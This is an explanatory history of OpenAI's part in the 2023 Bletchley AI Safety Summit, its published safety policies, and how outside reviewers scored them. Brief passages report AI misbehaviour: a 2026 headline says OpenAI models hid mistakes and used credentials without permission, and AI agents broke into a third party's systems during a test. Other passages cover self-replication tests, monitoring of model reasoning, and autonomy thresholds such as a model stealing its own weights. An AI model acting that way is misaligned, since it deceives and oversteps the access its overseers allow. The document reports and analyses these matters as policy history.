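# OpenAI at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and its published safety policies

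## The summit, the government's request and OpenAI's part in both

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking base near London where Alan Turing worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened it. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people came, including ministers, academics, civil society leaders and AI company executives.

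In September the government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the summit. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, voluntarily published its policies on 26 October, sent people to Bletchley Park, and on the second day joined the governments and companies that agreed on a plan for testing new models.

### Why the summit covered only frontier AI

The government limited the summit to frontier AI, which it defined as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* lists the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard as examples. It leaves out DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, because that model cannot perform as wide a range of tasks.

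UK officials set out their reasons in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants. They thought the two kinds of harm most likely to arise at the frontier were misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions. They acknowledged that AI also brings misinformation, discrimination and job losses, but argued that other international bodies and national policies were better placed to address these.

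The choice had critics. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had dismissed "frontier model" as an "undefinable moving-target term" that keeps existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Strait was right about the moving target, since a model can fall outside the definition just because newer ones overtake it, but the British definition did include the best models already in use. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported a broader complaint from trade unions and civil society groups, who called the event a "missed opportunity", partly because it favoured speculative future risks over harms already happening.

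The summit's best-known product is the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to work together to understand and manage the risks. Companies did not sign it, but the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) assigns developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems.

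### The request and its nine areas

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, made the request to the companies. The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dates it only to "last month". In a written update to Parliament on 19 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), Donelan reported that formal talks with countries and frontier AI organisations had begun on 4 September, but did not mention asking anyone for their policies.

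Donelan asked the companies to outline their safety policies "across nine areas of AI safety", according to the web page that collects their answers, part of the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). A paper of the same name (2023; the "Emerging Processes paper") explains the areas at length. It was published on 27 October, a day after the date on OpenAI's answer. But OpenAI's answer (2023) has nine sections that correspond to the nine areas, so the companies evidently had the list beforehand.

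| Area | What a company should do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | Set risk thresholds in advance, with the safeguards each requires, and be ready to pause if they are missing | Separate item in the UK paper |
| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | Test models for dangerous abilities; have people deliberately try to make them do harmful things (red teaming) | White House commitments |
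| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | Tell governments, other developers and the public what they each need to know about models, internal processes and incidents | White House commitments |
| 4. Security controls, including securing model weights | Guard against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run and alter it | White House commitments |
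| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws, as software firms do when they pay for bug reports | White House commitments |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | Help people tell whether AI made or changed a piece of content, for instance with watermarks | White House commitments |
| 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Study the dangers, work with outside researchers and share the findings | White House commitments |
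| 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Watch how people use a model after release, and stop harmful uses | Added by the UK |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | Check training data and remove what would make a model more dangerous | Added by the UK |

The White House commitments were voluntary pledges that seven companies made to the US government on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI reprinted all eight pledges in full in *Moving AI governance forward*, and the British paper has six areas drawn from them. The pledges and areas are easy to match. Two American pledges, one on exchanging information with governments and other companies and one on publishing a report with each major new model, correspond to the single British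 area of reporting and information sharing. The eighth pledge, to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, is not really a safety measure and has no British counterpart.

Some of the British wording was broader than that of the companies' earlier pledges to the White House. The companies had promised ways to recognise AI-made audio and images, whereas the corresponding British area covered AI-generated content in general. The White House research pledge emphasised bias, discrimination and privacy, while the British version included the emerging risks of frontier models. Where the American pledges mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Strait's objection about existing models therefore fits the American pledges better than the British definition.

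The UK added two areas, one covering what happens before training and the other what happens after release. Officials justified both by saying that managing risk would probably take more than the companies had promised in July.

Responsible capability scaling is the first and most demanding of the nine in the paper. Under it, a company makes its hardest decisions before it has a finished product to sell. It assesses a model's risks before developing it and again before releasing it. It decides in advance which outcomes it would not accept, such as a model that significantly raises the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, and commits to specific safeguards at each threshold. If a model reaches a threshold without those safeguards in place, the company stops development or release until they are. It also tells the authorities when a model has crossed a threshold, and again before release, after reassessing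 the remaining risk.

The British officials wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They suggested setting some of them deliberately low, because a developer might otherwise pass the dangerous level before noticing. They conceded that the science of testing models was too new for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably, so they advised companies to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well.

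OpenAI had made no promise of this kind to the White House. For the six areas drawn from the White House pledges, a company could answer Donelan by reporting on what it had already promised. This area required a policy on when to stop, and OpenAI could only describe one it was still developing.

### A menu, and who ordered from it

The Emerging Processes paper had no legal force. It stated that the government was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It described itself as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and warned that some of the measures might turn out to be technically infeasible or undesirable. Officials also acknowledged in the press release that safety best practices "have not yet been established for frontier AI development".

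The same officials also offered the paper to readers of the companies' policies as a guide to "what good policy might look like". That is close to inviting a comparison, and outside reviewers soon used the paper to score the companies, although it was a list of promising ideas that no company had agreed to adopt in full.

Accounts differ on how many companies answered. The press release of 27 October names six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Newspapers repeated that figure, including The Independent in *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push*. The government's page of company policies adds a seventh, Inflection, a start-up whose chief executive was then Mustafa Suleyman. The chair's summary of the summit also gives seven, so Inflection's policy most likely arrived a little late. Counting Google DeepMind as Google, these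 are the seven companies that had made the White House commitments in July.

The government made its request in September, and its paper and the companies' policies appeared at about the same time at the end of October. In a statement to Parliament on 9 November, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, Scully (2023) described the companies as having published their policies in response to the paper, which the dates do not support.

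### OpenAI at Bletchley Park

UKTN (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had said the summit would admit only companies "building the most powerful models". The final guest list was broader, and the UK government's list of confirmed attendees for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 40 industry and related organisations, including OpenAI, Sony, Salesforce and the trade body techUK. The list doesn't name individuals, but DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was there. Gill also named him as present in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

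What OpenAI's people did there is harder to establish. Most of the debates took place in private, as Data Center Dynamics noted in *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*. The first day was mainly eight roundtables, four on understanding the risks of frontier AI and four on improving its safety. That morning, UKAuthority reported in *UK government stages AI Safety Summit* that, according to Donelan's department, developers such as OpenAI would take part in the discussions on improving safety. It is unknown which of those four OpenAI joined or who spoke for it. In its summaries of the day, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government named the chairs but attributed nothing to anyone else.

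The summaries show what participants expected of companies like OpenAI. Donelan chaired the roundtable on how developers should scale up their models responsibly, where participants discussed the kind of policy she had asked the companies to publish. They thought the companies had made significant progress but had to have further-developed policies in place "in months, not years". They regarded company policies as a baseline that could not replace government standards and regulation, and they wanted trusted outside bodies to supply standard benchmarks. They also said developers had a duty to cooperate in safety research and to share data on how people use their systems.

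Participants in the roundtable on misuse concluded that "GPT4 and equivalents" already made it slightly easier for less skilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, is the only model named in the eight roundtable summaries. Participants in the scientists' roundtable said that the burden of proving AI safe should stay with the companies that sell it.

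On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met ministers from other countries. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on what Sunak's session agreed about testing, lists OpenAI as one of ten companies that took part. It again names no individuals, but Altman is the natural guess, since the government wrote elsewhere that chief executives of leading AI companies had joined the day's talks.

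In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it remained committed to the voluntary commitments set forth at Bletchley and at the later summit in Seoul. The Bletchley commitments are more plausibly the testing plan from Sunak's session than the Declaration, which OpenAI never signed.

To carry out the planned testing, the government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the same day, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. Its job was to examine new models before and after their release. Pre-deployment testing depended on the companies' cooperation, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the company gives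 them access.

The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, included messages of support from executives at seven companies. Altman wrote that the institute was ready to make important contributions to the science of measuring the risks of frontier systems. He called such work integral to OpenAI's mission and ended with "we look forward to working with the Institute in this effort". Neither he nor the other six executives mentioned giving the institute access to unreleased models. In the chair's summary, however, the government welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the institute so that it could test their models before release.

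## What OpenAI said in its October 2023 response

OpenAI titled its response to the British government *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. Much of it describes safety work that OpenAI had done before the government's request, especially the testing of GPT-4. The table sorts OpenAI's main statements by how far along the work was.

| Area | Done or in regular use | Under way | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
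| 1. Responsible capability scaling | A safety board shared with Microsoft | – | A policy on the risks of more capable models, and a team to write it |
| 2. Evaluations and red teaming | Outside experts tested GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 before release | Recruiting more outside testers | – |
| 3. Reporting | System cards (public documents on a model's tests, limits and risks) for DALL·E 2, GPT-4, GPT-4's vision features and DALL·E 3 | – | – |
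| 4. Security | Weights shared only with Microsoft; outside audits and trial break-ins | More protection against insiders | – |
| 5. Vulnerabilities | Bounties of $200 to $20,000 for reports of security flaws | A confidential channel for AI labs to warn each other | – |
| 6. Identifiers | – | A classifier to recognise DALL·E 3 images | Broad use of such methods in new frontier systems |
| 7. Research | A $1 million cybersecurity grant programme | A team working on the control of superintelligence | 20% of the computing power secured by June 2023 for that work |
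| 8. Misuse | Monitoring, and investigation of reported abuse | Faster responses | – |
| 9. Training data | Filters for unwanted material; ways for websites and artists to opt out | – | – |

OpenAI gave the least detail on misuse and training data, two of the three areas that had no counterpart in the White House pledges. It described investigating abuse and adjusting its policies, but gave no figures for how much abuse it found or how fast it acted. British officials were worried about training data that makes a model more dangerous, but OpenAI's examples of what it filtered out were hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that collect personal information. The rest of the training data section is mostly about letting people keep their work out of training, which has more to do with copyright than with safety.

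### What the testers of GPT-4 found

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts look for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; risks from connecting the model to other software tools; and an ability to copy itself. The response gives findings for all of these except the risks from connecting to tools.

For weapons, the red teamers chose a set of questions and researched them using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made the research quicker, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 would not by itself enable anyone to obtain such a weapon. It saw a danger in the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert. OpenAI did not give the number of testers or questions, so it is hard to tell how typical the savings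 of several hours were.

OpenAI had already described this testing in the system card it published when it launched GPT-4. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) drew on the card in March and called it "unusually explicit".

The security experts OpenAI hired found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough for the model to take in at once. It was poor at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Other testers tried it on phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into revealing sensitive information. GPT-4 struggled to list targets and to use recent information, but it drafted realistic messages when testers gave it background on a target. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such malicious requests and expanded its monitoring.

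The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC found early versions ineffective and concluded that the model was unlikely to succeed. The experiments were preliminary and used unfinished versions, so ARC partly inferred its conclusion about the released model.

OpenAI also had experts check whether DALL·E 3 could draw useful diagrams for making weapons. They found minimal risk because the diagrams were inaccurate, the model refused some requests, and an attacker would still need the materials.

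OpenAI's later findings on weapons and hacking were less reassuring. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated its new reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added corresponding safeguards. It described this decision as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By March 2026, it was also applying safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity, for the first time in a general-purpose model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

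### Marking images and warning other labs

To help people recognise AI-made images and sound, OpenAI was considering watermarks, classifiers (models trained to tell, for example, whether an image came from DALL·E 3) and metadata attached to the file. It was still testing its DALL·E 3 classifier internally. By May 2024 it had introduced a tool for identifying DALL·E 3 images, according to its safety update for the Seoul summit (OpenAI, 2024). It had also begun adding metadata under C2PA, a shared industry standard for recording where content comes from. This metadata helps only if nobody removes it. In its February 2025 progress report, OpenAI wrote that all DALL·E 3 images and Sora videos carried the metadata.

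The warning channel was a project of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI had founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in July 2023. Forum members were to use it to tell each other in confidence about dangerous abilities they found in their models, such as help with biological weapons, self-replication or deception. The February 2025 report mentions the Forum's guidance on best practice and its $10 million safety fund, but not a working channel.

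### A promised policy and its change of name

For responsible capability scaling, OpenAI promised a Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP). It would cover how OpenAI tests and monitors frontier models, what protective steps it takes and who is accountable for them. The response itself contains neither the specific thresholds nor the commitment to pause that the British paper called for.

A new team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, would write the policy and keep it up to date. In its announcement of the team, OpenAI listed the catastrophic risks it would track:

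- persuasion tailored to individuals
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model that copies itself and adjusts to survive

OpenAI also invited the public to suggest dangers it might have missed, and offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models. It received hundreds of entries, and about 70% of entrants stressed that its models could make malicious people more persuasive. The winning ideas included finding targets for blackmail and crashing planes by interfering with radio signals.

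Anthropic had already published a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI said it avoided the word "scaling" because a model's capabilities can jump without a significant increase in scale, for instance when researchers find a better algorithm. If a company ordered new tests only when it trained bigger models, it could miss a dangerous model of the same size as earlier ones. OpenAI intended its policy to cover more capable models whatever the cause of the improvement.

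OpenAI later edited this explanation in its response. On 31 October, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, published a review with contributions from Matthew Gray. The review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, quotes OpenAI as writing "We refer to our policy as a Risk-Informed Development Policy". The copy kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the same sentence but with the name "Preparedness Framework". That copy is still dated 26 October and doesn't note the change.

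Other documents confirm that the older name was the original. OpenAI's announcement of the Preparedness team still uses it, and Microsoft's response to the British government used it for OpenAI's unfinished policy. OpenAI dated the first version of its Preparedness Framework 18 December 2023, so it most likely changed the name in its response around then. It appears to have changed nothing else of substance, since the archived text still describes the policy as something OpenAI is developing. Anyone who reads only that copy will think OpenAI had settled on the name before the summit.

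### The safety board shared with Microsoft

OpenAI had not yet written the policy, but it pointed to an existing check, the Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, and that its reviews included finding out what a model could do. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for a review.

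OpenAI said openly that the board dealt only with deployment and did not decide whether to train a model of a given size or capability. The board therefore could not halt development in the way the British paper described. But OpenAI argued that the board had some features of a scaling policy, including its focus on the most capable systems and its emphasis on adversarial testing. OpenAI also said it would use lessons from the GPT-4 review in the new policy. It did not disclose the capability threshold or the board's members.

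Later accounts cast doubt on how well the arrangement worked. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had after the New Yorker investigation was published. OpenAI's response describes the GPT-4 review as a source of "valuable lessons" and does not mention the episode.

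A second allegation, against Altman, emerged in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought over its conversion into a profit-making company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Harrison Dupré does not name the model or the board. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. This may well be the same episode. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, four days after the summit.

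Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed Musk's allegations in general as sour grapes, meant to slow its growth and help his own AI company. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge threw out Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about money and OpenAI's founding mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati.

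OpenAI's later descriptions of how it makes safety decisions do not mention the joint board. In the May 2024 update, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each model and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the directors oversee them. The February 2025 report adds a committee of directors that can delay a release. Neither document explains what happened to the joint board, though OpenAI had warned in 2023 that the board's role might change. If these accounts are complete, OpenAI no longer needs another company's agreement to release its most capable models.

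### Superalignment and its 20%

OpenAI's most ambitious goal was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning how to get AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. Its main alignment method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI wrote that this method would fail once models became too clever for people to supervise reliably. Its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then use a great deal of computing power to run the research at scale.

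OpenAI planned to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by June 2023 to its Superalignment team. That amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. When OpenAI announced the team in July, it said it would spread the compute "over the next four years".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. Half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work described a regular budget far below the pledge and managers who routinely turned down requests for more. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

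The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Altman, who returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

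OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it did explain the reorganisation. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them apart. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn read their statement as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on controlling future ones.

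There are reasons to have safety researchers work alongside the people who build the models, but they do not explain the missing compute. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, but by then it had dissolved the team that was supposed to receive it.

### System cards since the summit

OpenAI continued to publish system cards, though not always on time. In its October 2023 response, it could point out that the cards for DALL·E 3 and GPT-4's vision features had appeared before those products reached ChatGPT users. GPT-4o, however, came out before its card. OpenAI demonstrated the model in May 2024 and published the card in August. It did report in May that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks, but its later list of cards gives no reason for the delay. Similarly, in the February 2025 report,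 OpenAI promised a card for deep research, its tool for long research tasks, "before we expand access", when some customers were already using the tool.

In April 2025 OpenAI committed to keep publishing its findings on severe risks "with each frontier model release", as it had done for six products from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1, released the same month, is not one of the six. The wording lets OpenAI decide which models count as frontier models, and it does not have to report on the others. Legislation has since reduced that freedom. OpenAI wrote a governance framework to comply with California and EU law, and the framework uses the two statutes' definitions of the models covered.

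The cards have also become much more detailed. The one for GPT-5.4 Thinking, published on 5 March 2026, covers topics ranging from health advice to the accidental deletion of users' files. Seven weeks later, OpenAI updated the section on whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking had done markedly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests in that section. After checking examples by hand, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably came from flaws in the grading. It plans to leave both groups out of future cards until it has fixed them. OpenAI was candid in publishing the poor results, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether the decline was real until the tests return.

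In September 2026 OpenAI went further by setting up a formal process to investigate and publicly report model behaviour it considers unexpected or concerning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026).

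## How outside reviewers rated the response

Within days of OpenAI's response, two sets of outside reviewers compared it with those of five other companies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published percentage scores. Nate Soares and Matthew Gray each ranked the companies in their review for MIRI.

| Company | Leverhulme score | Leverhulme grade | Soares's ranking | Gray's ranking |
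|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| Amazon | 58% | E | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | F | 6 | 6 |

The reviewers agreed about the top and bottom of the table but disagreed about OpenAI, which the Cambridge reviewers ranked fourth and MIRI ranked first or second.

### The Cambridge score

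In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues used the Emerging Processes paper as a checklist of 42 practices. A group of 15 researchers, including specialists in AI safety, regulation and forecasting, gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for "maybe" and 0 for a failure, for a maximum score of 84.

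The group called OpenAI's safety research excellent and its security controls slightly weaker than those of other labs. OpenAI lost most heavily on responsible capability scaling, which the UK government had divided into seven practices:

1. Assess a model's risks before developing it and before releasing it, and keep monitoring them.
2. Set thresholds in advance for how much risk is acceptable.
3. Commit in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains.
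4. Fit the safeguards to the stage a model has reached, from internal use to irreversible release.
5. Prepare to pause development or release if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards.
6. Share the details with governments and other AI companies.
7. Make named people accountable inside the company, and let outsiders verify that it keeps to its policy.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether its promised Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP) would contain thresholds, extra safeguards at each one, or preparations to pause.

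OpenAI was probably one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, since 62 out of 84 points is 73.8% and 63 is 75%. Raising a single "maybe" to "meets" would have closed the gap. Anthropic was well ahead, with about 69 points. OpenAI lost about 22 points in all, and the scaling practices can account for at most 14 of them if each counted once.

The group scored what companies had written, which may not match what they did. This is a bigger problem than the narrow margins, because a company could have raised its score just by writing a fuller answer. Microsoft's answer on scaling simply referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy, and Microsoft still finished a point ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic lost points on training data because it had apparently thought the question was about users' data.

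The group also described the list as best practice that companies "should be following", although the government had offered it only as a set of options. Every item carried the same weight, so preparing to halt a dangerous model earned the same credit as having a clear way to receive bug reports. Some later reviewers have used weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, has 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

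Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and published the scoring spreadsheet so that readers could try other scores. They found that some items did not distinguish between the companies. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, which the reviewers thought might mean the wording was too vague. None met the practices of letting outsiders examine training data or preparing for worst-case misuse by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

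### Why MIRI put OpenAI near the top

Soares and Gray assessed how good the policies were, not whether they matched the government's list. Soares placed OpenAI just behind Anthropic, mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of "ASL-4" models, its category for systems much more dangerous than those of 2023, more seriously in its policy. Gray rated the two companies' answers about equal and thought the comparison would depend on the RDP, which OpenAI had not yet written.

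Gray was impressed that OpenAI admitted people would be unable to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and called this "the real deal". Gray thought OpenAI's plan to solve the problem in four years was "wildly unrealistic", but valued it as a prediction that could turn out wrong and wanted other companies to make such predictions too. This kind of candour earned little credit on the Cambridge checklist, which probably explains much of the difference in OpenAI's position.

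Soares would nevertheless have given all six companies an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". Soares thought any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk, so no policy that lets a company keep building such systems could pass. The F is therefore a judgment on the whole industry, and readers can learn little about OpenAI in particular from it. Soares wanted governments to appoint panels of independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company was, so that nobody had to rely on the companies' own claims.

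Gray had doubts about the exercise itself, and questioned whether it mattered that one company offered at most $15,000 for a bug report while OpenAI offered $20,000. Unless a company refused to answer the question or said something plainly foolish, Gray wrote, "there isn't actually much to evaluate", and a meaningful judgment would need the companies' track records. Less than seven months later, OpenAI illustrated the point by disbanding the Superalignment team, whose work was behind the passage Gray had praised.

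### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI answered the main complaint on 18 December 2023, less than eight weeks after its response to the government, by publishing the promised policy under a new name. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four categories of catastrophic risk and four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The upper three were roughly as follows.

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
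|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example by halving the time they need | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Does this for all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job with connected tools |
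| Persuasion | As persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece | As persuasive as someone who can sway a whole country | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Model autonomy | Carries out chains of actions and acquires resources, such as server space | Does open-ended research work that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research entirely alone |

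OpenAI planned to score each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category with safeguards. If a model still scored critical in any category, OpenAI would stop developing it, except to make it safer. If a model scored high before safeguards, the company would also have to tighten security against theft. OpenAI would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. This was consistent with its earlier objection to the word "scaling".

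This was a large improvement on October when measured against the seven British practices. OpenAI now had regular risk assessments, thresholds, an explicit rule for stopping, and separate rules for development and release. It also treated restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard.

The thresholds were less exact than British officials had wanted. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and printed a sample scorecard with X% where the figures would go. It also described its safeguards mostly as measures it might take.

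OpenAI made the least progress on sharing information with governments. It promised to keep giving them access for testing, but did not promise to tell them when a model crossed a threshold. On accountability, it set up the Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders could make decisions without consulting it, and the board could reverse those decisions. OpenAI also promised independent audits, at intervals the advisory group would set.

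At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, agreed to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI rewrote its policy in the *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025. It dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. It kept thresholds for three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It moved nuclear threats, radiological threats and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research.

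OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, although most entrants in its 2023 contest had stressed it. The company now counted a harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and argued that persuasion did not meet that definition. It would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and by investigating abuse.

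OpenAI's 2023 rules already allowed it to release a model that scored high without safeguards, provided the safeguards brought it down to medium. Fortune (2025) therefore oversimplified the change when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The new rules replace the fixed limit on remaining risk with a judgment about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the time, ailabwatch made a similar complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calling the new version "clearly better but underspecified" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

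OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, find that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, a competitor's carelessness can lead OpenAI to lower its own standard, and the British paper had no such exception.

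OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

### A second framework, for legal purposes

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document to explain how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

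The legal document is broader in some respects. The risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than thousands of casualties. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and including manipulation restores part of what OpenAI had dropped with persuasion. OpenAI set three capability tiers for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework.

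### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its stopping rule in the summer of 2026. AI agents had broken into a third party's systems during a hacking test, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run.

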